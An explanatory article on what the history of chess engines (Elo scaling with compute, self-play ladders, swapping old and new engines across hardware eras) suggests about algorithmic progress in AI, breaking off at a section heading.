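# What progress in chess engines can tell us about algorithmic progress in neural networks

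## Chess engines, ratings and the question forecasters ask of them

A chess engine is a program that picks moves by searching possible continuations and scoring the positions it reaches. Programmers have worked on them since about 1950. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, and today's best engines are far stronger than any human. Over those decades, computers became vastly faster and programmers found much better ways to search and score positions.

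People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) want to know how much of it comes from bigger computers and how much from better algorithms. In most of AI, the two have improved together, so their effects are hard to separate. Separating them is easier in chess because many old engines still run, a modern computer can imitate a slow one, and a single rating scale covers the results.

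### How a classical engine works

The basic design of a chess engine goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon. His *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) first explains why no machine can play perfectly by brute force. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by White and one reply by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives 10^120. A machine that examined one variation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. An engine therefore has to stop searching well before the end of the game and give a numerical score to the position where it stops.

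That number comes from an evaluation function. In Shannon's version, a queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn subtracts half a point, and each legal move adds a tenth. The score is White's total minus Black's. If White is a pawn up and has five more legal moves than Black, the position scores +1.5. Shannon offered his weights as rough estimates. Later programmers added terms for things like king safety and eventually set the weights by massive testing, but people still chose what the formula counted.

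The engine chooses a move by assuming that each side will play what is best for itself. Shannon gave a small example in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. If Black always chooses the most damaging reply, White's three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the one worth +1. This procedure is called minimax, and an engine can repeat it to any depth. Chess programmers count depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one side.

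Depth matters because the formula does not account for the moves that follow. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the formula scores White as a queen ahead. One more ply of search corrects the error. This is why Shannon wanted to apply the formula only to quiet positions, and why modern engines follow captures and checks beyond their nominal depth.

Each extra ply multiplies the work, and progress in search has largely come from making that multiplier smaller. The main tool is alpha-beta pruning, which the computer scientist Kenneth Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* with an example like this. Suppose the engine has already found a move worth 3 for White. It turns to another move and finds that Black's first reply holds White to 2. It can drop that move, because Black's remaining replies could only make it worse for White. The final choice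 is as good as if the engine had searched everything. Regan puts the multiplier at about 6 per ply when this kind of pruning works well, even though a position has 30 to 40 legal moves.

Later techniques cut the search further. With late-move reductions, the engine searches the few most promising moves to full depth and the rest less deeply. Together with other shortcuts, this brings the multiplier below 2, but the engine may overlook a subtle threat until it has searched much deeper.

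Search depth grows only with the logarithm of compute. A computer a thousand times faster adds about two plies to a search whose size multiplies by 35 at each ply, about four plies if the multiplier is 6, and about ten if it is 2. A better algorithm therefore also changes how much depth a faster computer adds, which complicates dividing the credit between algorithms and hardware.

### The Elo scale

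Chess measures strength in Elo ratings. The difference D between two players' ratings predicts the stronger player's average score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw one half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

| Rating difference D | 10^(−D/400) | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.562 | 0.640 |
| 400 | 0.100 | 0.909 |
| 1,100 | 0.0018 | 0.998 |

Every 400 points of rating difference multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. With a gap of 1,100 points, the weaker side can expect about one point in 560 games, so a direct match is a poor way to measure the gap. Testers can measure it better by linking the two engines through opponents of intermediate strength and adding up the rating differences, or by handicapping the stronger engine until the match is close.

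On the World Chess Federation's scale, 2200 marks a master and 2500 a grandmaster, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Engines are rated far above 3000, but on separate lists. A rating is meaningful only within the pool of players who produced it, and Regan points out that games between computers do not connect to the human system. The research group AI Impacts estimates that machine ratings overtook human ones in 2006, when the engine Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 on a Swedish list and Kasparov 2851 on the human one. The date is approximate because the two ratings come from different pools.

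Elo ratings may also have a ceiling. Regan imagines an engine solid enough to draw a fixed share of its games against any opponent. If that share were 20 per cent, even a perfect player would score only 90 per cent against it, and by the Elo formula could be rated at most about 380 points above it. Gains in Elo should therefore shrink as engines approach perfect play, however good the research behind them.

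### The engines that recur

Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions a second on 32 processors, according to IBM's *Deep Blue* page. Its designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), credited its victory to special chips and massive parallelism, as well as to search extensions, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. A version of Fritz, a commercial program for personal computers, won the world computer championship in 1995. Regan lists version 10 of Rebel, another commercial engine of the 1990s, as scoring half a point in two games against the grandmaster Viswanathan Anand. Stockfish, an open-source engine with a large community of developers, has been at or near the top of the rating lists since the early 2010s and has used a small neural network (NNUE) to score positions since 2020. Leela Chess Zero uses a much larger network, which learned chess by playing against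 itself.

Programmers write a classical engine's rules for evaluating positions, but a neural network's skill comes from training, which adjusts many numerical weights until the network's outputs are good. Training takes far more computation than a single use of the network, so a count of the computation done during play can miss most of the computation behind the skill.

### Compute, algorithmic progress and compute-equivalent gain

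Compute is the amount of calculation a program uses. Training compute is what a network uses while it learns, and running compute is what an engine uses while it plays or a language model uses while it answers. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained the language model GPT-4, and describes the cost of running such a model for one user as extremely low by comparison.

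A classical engine's search is usually measured in nodes, the positions it visits. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), a post by hippke on the online forum LessWrong, gives a typical figure of 36.8 million nodes per move. This is for the computer behind one widely used rating list, which searches 9.2 million nodes per second for about four seconds per move.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in what a program achieves with a fixed amount of compute. Researchers measure it with the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which an old method's compute would have to grow to match a new method. If an old engine needs 10 million nodes a move to play at 2800 Elo and a new engine needs 1 million, the gain is 10. Davidson and colleagues start with a system that uses an amount of compute C, add the improvement, and ask what larger amount C′ the unimproved system would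 need to perform as well. The gain is then C′/C.

Alpha-beta pruning shows why a single number may not be enough to describe an algorithm's gain. With 35 legal moves in every position, a full search of four plies visits about 1.5 million final positions, while a pruned search in which the number of positions grows sixfold with each ply visits about 1,300. Both find equally good moves, so the gain from pruning is a little over 1,100-fold. At eight plies, it is 1.3 million-fold. An improvement of this kind is scale-dependent, so any figure for its gain has to come with the amount of compute, or the level of play, at which it holds. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain between two ways of training a neural network as a function of compute, so a single multiplier is the value of that function at one amount of compute.

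The term "algorithmic progress" is also used broadly for neural networks. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho counts any reduction in the training compute needed for a given capability, whether it comes from better algorithms or better data, and admits that the term is a bit of a misnomer for the two combined. Forecasters multiply actual compute by the efficiency gain to get "effective compute", the amount an older method would have needed to reach the same capability.

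### What forecasters want to know

Forecasters want to know how fast AI would improve if compute growth slowed or research effort rose sharply. The past rate of progress is not enough to answer this, because compute and research effort were both rising throughout.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, and conservatively estimates that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year.

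Dividing one by the other leaves a factor of roughly 2.5 a year for algorithms. If algorithms improved at their own pace whatever the supply of chips, AI would keep that yearly gain even after compute stopped growing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead assumes that researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Its model tracks the length of task that AI systems can complete, and halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. This result depends mostly on the assumption, which rules out AI systems rapidly improving their own software without more hardware.

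Forecasters also ask how much efficiency each doubling of research effort yields, because effort could multiply within a few years if AI systems took over AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites estimates from several kinds of software in which doubling effort generally more than doubled performance or efficiency, and it puts the chance that such a feedback loop would accelerate progress at roughly even. Such estimates require fields where researchers can measure efficiency over a long period.

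### Why chess

In July 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked for such measurements in chess in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano 2021). He credits the question to a discussion with Carl Shulman, who also researches the future of AI. Christiano wanted to know how easy it is to improve software, and especially what would happen if investment in research grew enormously because AI was doing the research. He offered up to $10,000 for experiments that would play old and new engines against each other on computers from both eras.

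He wrote that chess was "not the most relevant domain to future AI" but had an unusually long history and an unusually clear measure of performance. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has played engines against one another in thousands of games at tournament speed, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the top rating on its list from 1984 to 2018. Progress was close to a straight line, with no jump worth ten years or more of earlier progress. The one notable jump, worth about four years, came in 2008, when the association brought in faster computers at about the same time as a strong new version of Rybka reached the top. The rating list alone doesn't show which of the two contributed more, which is a good reason to run experiments.

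Chess has also kept the same measure of performance, Christiano observed, while researchers in image recognition have moved on to harder and harder tasks. One can therefore compare how much compute each engine needs to reach a given level of play. Progress in language models is much harder to measure, according to Epoch AI, because developers often do not publish their training compute and tests become too easy before they can show a long trend.

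Finally, many of the programs still run. In the discussion under Christiano's request, hippke reported installing a 1998 version of Fritz on a modern Windows computer, "with some headache". Older programs are harder to find. Cray Blitz was the world computer champion in 1983, but when another commenter asked Harry Nelson, one of its programmers, for that year's version, he no longer had the source code.

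Christiano thought a modern engine might owe part of its advantage to being suited to modern machines, because programmers write engines for the computers they have. That part of the advantage would not help on an old machine. He therefore wanted to separate three contributions: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He considered the size of the first important for predicting what a surge of research would achieve. He wrote that public information made it easy to separate better software from bigger computers, but not to work out how much of the software improvement came from adapting to them.

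Some readers doubted that the answer would teach them much about AI. One objected that choosing a field with a long, steady record is a kind of selection. In this reader's view, chess improved through an accumulation of small, chess-specific tricks, whereas in other fields a single paper has cut the compute needed by many orders of magnitude. Christiano replied that machine learning is also "a slow accumulation of little tricks", and that he knew of very few such leaps on problems people already cared about. He argued that if doubling research effort doubled performance in several fields, that would be some evidence about neural networks, and that he would trust the extrapolation less if such returns proved rare. That is a reasonable use of chess, but it makes the value of the chess results depend on results from other fields. The objection about selection also stands, because Christiano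 picked chess in large part for its ease of measurement.

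## Measuring how much strength extra compute buys

The most direct measurement keeps the engine fixed and changes only its compute. A tester sets up two copies of the same program, gives one of them twice as much time per move (or twice as many nodes), and plays a long match between them. If the faster copy scores an average of s per game, its lead in Elo is

D = 400 × log10(s / (1 − s))

The tester then halves the compute of both copies and plays another match. After a dozen matches, the tester adds up the rating gaps to get the engine's rating at each level of compute.

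In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke measured this by matching copies of Stockfish 8, a version from 2016, that had different amounts of compute. The public rating list CCRL provided the starting point, a rating of 3302 for Stockfish 8 when it searched about 17.5 million nodes per move. At 7.8 million nodes a second, that takes 2.24 seconds per move, or 90 seconds for a game of 40 moves. Hippke used the free program cutechess-cli to play the 90-second copy against a 45-second copy, and halved the compute twelve times in all.

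### Belle, Houdini 3 and Stockfish 8

Ken Thompson pioneered such matches in the early 1980s with Belle, a chess machine that was then the world computer champion. He varied the search depth instead of the time. In 1982, according to *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000), Thompson played 20-game matches between copies of Belle that differed by one ply, at depths of 3 to 8 plies. Each extra ply was worth 246 points on average. A year later, he and Joe Condon played every depth from 4 to 9 plies against every other, again in 20-game matches, and the average gain per ply was 217 points.

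To compare these figures with later ones, we have to convert plies into doublings of compute. Monty Newborn, another computer chess researcher, had suggested that doubling a program's speed adds 100 points. Condon and Thompson assumed that each extra ply multiplies the compute needed by 5.5 (the branching factor). An extra ply then requires log2(5.5), or about 2.46, doublings. At 100 points per doubling, it should add 246 points, which they rounded to 250.

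The agreement with the 1982 result is partly luck, because 20 games are too few to measure the gap precisely. Belle searching 5 plies scored 14.5 points out of 20 against Belle searching 4, a gap of 168 Elo. With the error formula that Heinz uses, the 95 per cent range for that gap is about 20 to 425 Elo. A match of 1,000 games with the same average score would narrow the range to between 145 and 193 Elo. Heinz reviewed the published self-play experiments and concluded that none included enough games to measure a gap reliably.

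Heinz then ran a much larger experiment with Fritz 6, playing 14,650 games between copies whose search depths differed by one ply. Searching 7 plies instead of 6 was worth 169 points, but searching 12 instead of 11 was worth only 84. This was the first statistically solid evidence that extra search brings diminishing returns in chess. In *Self-Play*, Haworth recalculated the confidence levels and found they were higher than Heinz had claimed.

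Kai Laskos, a contributor to the computer chess forum TalkChess, measured the same effect in nodes. For *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, he played the commercial engine Houdini 3 against itself, with about 5,000 games in each of the fastest matches and about 1,000 in the slowest. In the first match, the copy with 4,000 nodes per move won 3,862 games, drew 786 and lost 352 against the copy with 2,000. Its average score of 0.851 corresponds to a gap of 303 points. The table sets his results beside hippke's. Its node counts are rounded, and hippke's actual counts are slightly higher than shown.

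| Nodes per move | Houdini 3: Elo gain | Houdini 3: draws | Houdini 3: wins per loss | Stockfish 8: Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 → 4,000 | 303 | 16% | 11.0 | – |
| 4,000 → 8,000 | 280 | 18% | 9.9 | 335 |
| 8,000 → 16,000 | 237 | 23% | 7.8 | 201 |
| 16,000 → 32,000 | 208 | 27% | 6.6 | 277 |
| 32,000 → 64,000 | 179 | 33% | 5.8 | 86 |
| 64,000 → 128,000 | 156 | 38% | 5.2 | 175 |
| 128,000 → 256,000 | 136 | 43% | 4.7 | 53 |
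| 256,000 → 512,000 | 134 | 47% | 5.4 | 67 |
| 512,000 → 1 million | 115 | 51% | 4.8 | 108 |
| 1 → 2 million | 93 | 57% | 4.1 | 35 |
| 2 → 4 million | 79 | 61% | 3.6 | 28 |
| 4 → 8 million | 78 | 64% | 4.1 | 20 |
| 8 → 16 million | 68 | 67% | 3.9 | 14 |

Both engines gain less and less from each doubling, but Stockfish 8 seems to stop improving much sooner. It would be a mistake to rely on the last few numbers in its column.

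The 14-point gap comes from only 100 games, and even if 80 of them were draws, the margin of error would be about 30 points either way.

Other tests of Stockfish, over roughly the same range of nodes, found much larger gains. *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the Stockfish project, reports that eight times the thinking time added 218 points over 1,000 games, or about 73 per doubling. In *time odds matches* (2021), a series of tests on the website of the engine Rebel, Stockfish 11 gained 74 points when its time per move rose from four seconds to eight, and another 54 when it rose to sixteen. The openings may explain part of the difference. The command that hippke published specifies no opening positions, so the games probably began from the normal starting position, where two copies of a strong engine usually draw.

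### Where the 70-point rule holds

Chess programmers often say that a doubling of speed is worth about 70 points. Laskos fitted a rough formula to the Houdini results, in which N is the number of nodes per move before the doubling:

gain ≈ 18,100 / (ln N)²

This gives about 313 points at 2,000 nodes, 70 at 10 million and 42 at a billion. The rule is therefore accurate for Houdini 3 at around 10 million nodes per move, about what a single processor core of the time could search in a fast game.

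A contributor to the forum thread *Elo points gain from doubling time* reached a similar number without self-play. Seven versions of the engine Komodo were on the rating lists in both 32-bit and 64-bit forms, which were identical except that the 64-bit form ran almost exactly twice as fast. At the slower time limit, the 64-bit form was rated 71 points higher on average, with gains between 62 and 82 points across the seven versions. In games ten times faster, the average gain was about 90 points.

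The range in which the rule works depends on the engine. According to *time odds matches*, Fruit 2.1, rated about 2700, gained 112 to 124 points from each doubling of thinking time between one and sixteen seconds per move. Stockfish 14, about 1,000 points stronger, gained 38 from the first of those doublings and 24 from the last. Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, puts the gain for today's top engines at almost zero but gives no measurements.

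### Nodes, seconds or plies

Counting nodes makes a result independent of the computer, but engines do different amounts of work at each node. For example, Stockfish's neural network saves time by updating its previous calculation when a piece moves instead of starting again. *Useful data* reports that when the developers switched this shortcut off, the engine's speed fell from 1.29 million to 0.70 million nodes a second, and its strength fell by 68 points. A match with a fixed number of nodes would not have shown this loss, because both versions search the same positions.

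Timed games do capture such savings, but their results depend on the computer and on how well the engine uses it. Stockfish gained 179 points from running on eight processor threads instead of one, compared with 218 points from running on one thread for eight times as long. A tester could also count processor operations, and hippke used published instruction speeds in an earlier version of the experiment. He later judged it better to measure nodes per second directly, because benchmarks on real computers also reflect factors such as memory speed.

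Search depth in plies is the least reliable measure of compute for modern engines, because they search some lines much more deeply than others. Stockfish 10 needs to search about 338 times as many nodes as Stockfish 17 to reach a reported depth of 49, so the same depth can require very different amounts of compute.

### Memory, books, tables and the opponent's time

Engines keep a hash table in memory of positions they have already searched. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* estimates that the table's size changes Stockfish's strength by only a few Elo, which is true as long as the table does not fill up. In the Stockfish project's tests, version 15.1 lost no measurable strength when its table shrank from 64 megabytes to 16, but it lost 48 Elo at 1 megabyte. In games four times as long, it lost 95 Elo when the table shrank from 256 megabytes to 1.

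Endgame tables list the correct result of every position with only a few pieces left. The largest cover seven pieces and take up 140 terabytes. The estimate by hippke that they add about 50 points looks high, because the Stockfish project measured a gain from six-piece tables of 16 points for Stockfish 8 and less than 3 for Stockfish 15. Opening books, which supply prepared first moves, have only a small influence, according to hippke.

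An engine can also "ponder", or search during the opponent's turn. By hippke's estimate, this gives it about 50 per cent more time, but only about 60 per cent of the work is useful because the engine has to predict the opponent's move. Pondering is therefore similar to having 30 per cent more time, which adds about 26 points if a doubling adds 70. Even with the high figure for endgame tables, these factors together add little more strength than one doubling of compute.

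### Why self-play exaggerates

Two versions of the same engine tend to show a larger rating gap when they play each other than when they play a mixed field. When hippke compared an old and a new Stockfish, the gap was much wider in the developers' own tests than on the CCRL list.

The likely reason is that two versions of one engine share most of their weaknesses. If both misjudge a certain kind of pawn structure, neither can exploit the other's mistake, so deeper search or better code decides most of the games. A different engine can exploit the mistake against both versions. Some of their losses then have nothing to do with the difference between them, and their scores end up closer together. The "contempt" setting in some engines can also widen the gap. It makes an engine avoid draws by assuming that its opponent is weaker, and a contributor to *Elo gain by core doubling* points out that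 this increases the measured gain from a doubling.

Self-play may only slightly exaggerate the gains from speed alone. Laskos's results from Houdini's self-play predict gains of 98 and 62 points under the conditions where Komodo gained about 90 and 70 on the rating lists. The comparison involves two different engines, but it gives no sign that self-play comes close to doubling the gap.

Adding up steps could introduce another error. In the discussion of the Houdini ladder, Uri Blass suggested that a direct match between copies with n and 4n nodes would show a smaller gap than the sum of the two doublings. Laskos expected the opposite, if anything. The results in *time odds matches* slightly favour Laskos. Stockfish 14's four doublings from one to sixteen seconds add up to 112 points, while the direct match gives about 121. For Komodo Dragon 2.5, the figures are 154 and about 185. Each match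 had only a few hundred games, so these differences could be chance, but there is no evidence that adding up the steps inflates the total.

### Why the curve flattens

Much of the flattening comes from draws. Elo counts a draw as half a win, so the rating gap between two players shrinks as more of their games end in draws, even if one of them almost never loses. H. G. Muller, a chess programmer, gave an example in *Elo points gain from doubling time*. One player wins 9.9 per cent of games, draws 90 per cent and loses 0.1 per cent. Another wins 10.9 per cent, draws 88 per cent and loses 1.1 per cent. Both score about 55 per cent, which puts them about 35 points ahead of their opponents, but the second player loses 11 times as often.

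In the Houdini results, the gain per doubling halves from 136 points to 68 between 128,000 and 16 million nodes, but throughout that range the faster copy wins roughly four or five games for each one it loses. Adam Hair found the same pattern with another engine, Gaviota, in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*. As he raised the starting compute from 2,000 nodes to 128,000, the gain from a doubling fell from 194 points to 124. When he left out the draws, it fell only from 265 to 245.

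The choice of openings has an equally large effect. With the same time limit, Stockfish 17 beat Stockfish 14 by 164 points from unbalanced opening positions and by 72 from more balanced ones. The Stockfish project also uses a scale that ignores tied pairs of games, and on that scale the two results were 221 and 205.

Sven Schüle disputed that Elo was at fault, replying to Muller in the forum that two players who draw nearly all their games really are about equal. That is reasonable for predicting match results. For measuring progress, it is safer to find how much extra time the weaker engine needs to tie a match, because a tie indicates equal strength on any rating scale.

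At the bottom of the Houdini ladder, the advantage from a doubling shrinks even when draws are left out, with the number of wins per loss falling from 11 to about 5. Some flattening is also unavoidable as engines approach perfect play. Laskos once extended his curve to infinite compute and estimated that a perfect engine would be rated about 4,810 Elo, some 1,640 points above Houdini 3. In 2020, in a thread called *Doubling of time control*, he withdrew such general claims, saying that the answer depends on the openings, the opponents and how the rating formula treats draws.

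The gain from extra compute also depends on the engine. Stockfish 14 and Komodo Dragon 2.5 were almost equally strong at one second per move, but Dragon gained more from the next four doublings of time. Guid and Bratko (2007) used three engines to analyse more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games, and found that diminishing returns depended partly on the quality of the evaluation function. Developers also tune their engines for particular conditions. According to hippke, they do most of their testing in very fast games, at a few million nodes per move, and nobody optimises for much less than that. Part of the steep loss at the bottom of the ladders may therefore occur because engines aren't tuned for so little compute.

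Better search can also offset the flattening. A forum member was stunned that doubling the speed still added 70 points, as it had 20 years earlier, when engines were 1,000 points weaker. Ed Schröder, who wrote the engine Rebel, attributed this to a fall in branching factors from between 3 and 4 to between 1.5 and 2. Doubling the speed adds a little over half a ply at a branching factor of 3.5, and about one and a quarter plies at 1.75.

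## Swapping engines and computers between eras

A self-play ladder shows how much one engine gains from extra compute. To measure the gain from better software, a tester has to play engines from different periods against each other and handicap one until the match is even.

Chess programmers were arguing about whether hardware or software drove progress well before forecasters took an interest. In *Hardware vs Software*, the forum member michiguel quoted one programmer's account of a 2008 tournament at which a colleague had credited the rise in ratings to hardware. The programmer disagreed, citing alpha-beta pruning as his first example. A few years later, Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, described a match meant to settle the same argument. The engine Komodo 8 ran on a smartphone and played a top engine from 2006 running on a desktop computer about 50 times faster. Komodo won, and Silver used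 the result to put its strength on the phone at well over 3000 Elo. The match doesn't show how much slower the phone could have been, so 50 times is only a lower bound on the speed disadvantage that the newer software could overcome.

### Christiano's two matches

Christiano's design in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* uses the size of the handicap as its result. The tester picks an old engine and a new one, each close to the best of its time, and a typical computer from each period.

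In the old-computer match, the old engine plays on its own computer, and the tester cuts the new engine's compute until it can only just win. In the new-computer match, the new engine plays on its own computer, and the tester raises the old engine's compute until it can compete. In Christiano's made-up example, the new engine might need only 1 per cent of the old computer's compute, a 100-fold gain, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new computer's compute.

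The old-computer match isolates the improvement in software because the old programmers designed their engine for that amount of compute and that level of play. If a later engine does the same job with a hundredth of the compute, it would have been as useful to them as a hundredfold increase in compute. In the new-computer match, the old engine has to reach a level its programmers never aimed at, using far more compute than they could test. The result combines the general improvement in software with the new engine's adaptation to bigger computers. In Christiano's example, adaptation would account for the remaining factor of 100.

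Programmers adapt engines to the computers of their time, partly by using parts that older machines lacked, such as multiple processor cores. According to hippke, almost all engines before about 1996 used multiple cores badly or not at all. Stockfish gains an especially large lead over its rivals when many cores are available, because its programmers found good ways for the cores to share one hash table. Programmers also adopt techniques that help mainly in deep searches, and they tune an engine's settings at the speeds they expect it to run at.

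However, the two matches could give very different results even if computers had never improved. Suppose the old engine searches every line and the new one differs only in using alpha-beta pruning. Both periods have the same computer, which can search about 1.7 million positions per move. With the growth rates used earlier (35-fold per ply without pruning, sixfold with it), the matches come out like this:

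| | Depth to match | Old engine needs | New engine needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old-computer match | 4 plies | 1.5 million positions | 1,300 | about 1,200 |
| New-computer match | 8 plies | 2.25 trillion positions | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |

The gain is over a thousand times larger in the match on the new computer, even though nobody adapted anything to it. So the difference between Christiano's two numbers includes both adaptation and the ordinary dependence of the gain on scale, and the matches alone can't separate the two effects.

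The old-computer match matters more for predicting the effect of a surge in research. Christiano warned that this match understates progress if programmers have stopped improving engines for small computers, and Stockfish's developers do tune their engine for larger searches.

### What a fair swap has to control

For the old engine and computer, Christiano suggested the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship and the hardware it ran on there. For the new engine, he suggested the version of Stockfish that had won a recent season of the Top Chess Engine Championship. He wanted to avoid comparing an expensive old machine with a cheap modern one. For the match on the old computer, he would accept any modern engine that played well on tiny computers, even if it was not the best on a big one.

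The tester should control memory as carefully as speed. A new engine slowed to 1995 speed but given a 2020-sized hash table has more memory than anyone had in 1995, so Christiano wanted to limit it to the old machine's memory. He was less sure how much memory to give an old engine running with thousands of times more compute, and suggested scaling memory and compute together unless someone had a more realistic idea.

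Endgame tables, opening books and learned rules may have been produced with large computers, and an engine that uses them benefits from that calculation while doing little extra work during the game. Christiano preferred to leave out anything that programmers in the old engine's day didn't have the computing power to produce, because otherwise the experiment would attribute gains from larger computers to human research. For the same reason, he wanted to use a version of Stockfish from before NNUE.

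The time limits should be similar in both periods. Championship games can be much longer than the games programmers use for testing, and Christiano would have shortened them to match. He thought pondering could change the answer by at most a factor of two and wasn't worth the trouble.

Testers also have to choose how to slow down a modern engine. Drost (2020), in *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move*, wanted Stockfish to play with only about 18,000 nodes per move and found it easier to cap the nodes than to slow the processor. A cap may interrupt the search at an awkward moment, and it stops the engine from saving time on easy moves for hard ones. But if the tester gives the engine a few milliseconds instead, delays in the testing program start to matter. Drost considered the cap a compromise that made Stockfish slightly weaker than a proper time limit would.

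Finally, the result of a match can depend on which two engines are playing. For example, the new engine might exploit a specific weakness in the old engine's play. Christiano therefore wanted to check the result against a third engine. If the old and new engines are equally strong after the handicap, they should score about the same against the third.

In a later exchange with hippke, Christiano reduced all this to four speeds and four curves. The speeds are how many nodes per second each engine searches on each computer. The curves show each engine's rating at different numbers of nodes per move, once with the old computer's memory and once with the new one's. From these, anyone could work out the result of either match, including versions that would take too long to play.

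### Stockfish 8 on the computers of the 1990s

A year before Christiano asked for this experiment, Hippke had already done much of the half that runs modern engines on old computers. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), he looked for a hardware overhang, a situation in which existing computers could already support much stronger play if better algorithms were known. He asked how old a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with modern software.

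He played about 10,000 games between Stockfish 8, slower copies of itself and a series of older engines, whose ratings anchored the scale. He then used old benchmarks to convert Stockfish's node counts into millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and matched those speeds to the years when such processors were on sale. He estimated that the compute figures could be off by perhaps 20 per cent and the dates by up to two years.

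At 68 MIPS, Stockfish 8 played at 2850 Elo, about Kasparov's rating. A 100 MHz 486 processor, introduced in 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS. By this estimate, an ordinary desktop computer running Stockfish 8 could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue beat him with 480 special-purpose chess chips. Hippke estimated the overhang at slightly more than ten years at its widest, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute. It was smaller on still older machines, and he suspected that no algorithm could do much with so little computation.

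Hippke later called Stockfish 8 the strongest engine of 2020, but by then it was four years old and Stockfish 11 was about 150 points stronger at full speed. He didn't measure how much of that gain would remain on a 486.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the 2021 rerun, used measured node speeds instead of MIPS. It moved the date of the hardware on which Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997. Engines of the period did not reach that level on a personal computer until about 2006. Hippke again estimated the overhang at about ten years, but now described the gap in his first version as more like 15.

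The 1997 date doesn't fit the other numbers in the rerun. On its ladder, Stockfish 8 reaches 2850 Elo at about 83,000 nodes per move. Hippke lists a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 at 6,200 nodes per second and a 33 MHz 386 from 1989 at 1,000. The Pentium would therefore need about 13 seconds per move and the 386 about 83 seconds. A tournament game with 40 moves in two hours allows three minutes per move, so by these figures even the 386 was fast enough. The 1997 date is right only if the engine had a few seconds per move. Hippke warned that matching speeds to years before 2000 could be off by "a factor of a few", but this discrepancy is larger, so his ten-year overhang may well be too small.

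Two things could move the answer back towards Hippke's. He kept memory constant in the 2020 experiment, which he admitted might be unrealistic for very old machines, and Stockfish had to be recompiled with fewer processor instructions to run on them. The second could also move the answer the other way, because Hippke thought that a programmer who properly adapted Stockfish to an old processor might make it a few times faster.

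### Fritz and the choice of level

Hippke also graphed the comparison Christiano had originally suggested, between Fritz, the 1995 champion, and a modern engine. They chose Stockfish 8 as the modern engine so that the compute used to train a neural network wouldn't affect the result.

At the 1995 level of play, hardware contributed considerably more than software. A team could have won the 1995 championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute by using the newer software, or by spending far less than a thousandth as much on compute with the old software and the newer hardware. Over 20 years, a 50-fold gain is a doubling about every three and a half years, and a 1,000-fold gain is a doubling every two.

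At the strength of the best engines in 2015, the order is reversed, and software looks far more important than hardware. The old program improves so slowly with extra compute that no practical amount would bring it up to the modern level. The engines and the history are the same in both comparisons, so the reversal comes only from the level of play the tester chose as the target.

The 50-fold figure implies that a team in 1995 with access to the next 20 years of chess research could have matched the leader with a fiftieth of the compute. The advantage would have been larger against Deep Blue, which depended on much more hardware. But hippke and Christiano shared the Fritz result without a full write-up, so 50 is better treated as an order of magnitude than as a precise measurement. It is probably an underestimate, because Stockfish 8 wasn't tuned for such small searches.

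### Why 1,000 defeats measure so little

For the other half of the experiment, hippke wanted to run an old engine on a new computer. He first chose Fritz, but versions from before 2001 used a private interface that his match program couldn't control. On the advice of Stefan Pohl, who tests chess engines, he switched to Rebel 6, which Ed Schröder had converted to the standard interface. Rebel still needed an adaptor that took time on every move, so hippke gave it an extra second to keep it from losing on time.

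*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that Stockfish 14 won all 1,000 games against Rebel 6 in an overnight run.

The Elo formula turns a score of zero into an infinite rating difference, so the match gives only a rough lower bound on the gap. Rebel 6 was rated 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium and Stockfish 13 was rated 3544, a difference of 1,129 points. With that gap, the formula gives the weaker side an average of 0.0015 points per game, or one draw in about 330 games if all its points come from draws. (Hippke expected only one in 2,199.) The chance of 1,000 straight losses would then be about 5 per cent. The gap was therefore probably at least 1,130 points, but a gap of 1,500 or 3,000 could have produced the same result.

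More games at the same time limit would eventually have produced a few draws. Hippke estimated that getting ten draws would take 15 days on one processor core. Those draws would have measured only how far apart the engines were on equal hardware, whereas Christiano wanted to know how much extra compute Rebel needed to catch up.

If each doubling of compute added 70 rating points, Rebel would need about 16 doublings, or 65,000 times the compute, to make up 1,129 points. A game in which Stockfish used 30 seconds would then take Rebel more than three weeks. Rebel may not gain 70 points per doubling over such a wide range, so the estimate could be too high or too low. Christiano had expected that the match might be too expensive to finish, and was willing to accept rough bounds from a few games.

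Slowing Stockfish down would even the match, but hippke pointed out that this is a different experiment, which again measures how a modern engine performs on an old computer. He instead compared two versions of Stockfish eight years apart, which were close enough in strength for the older one to catch up when he gave it more time.

### Fruit 2.1 at odds of 1,000 to 1

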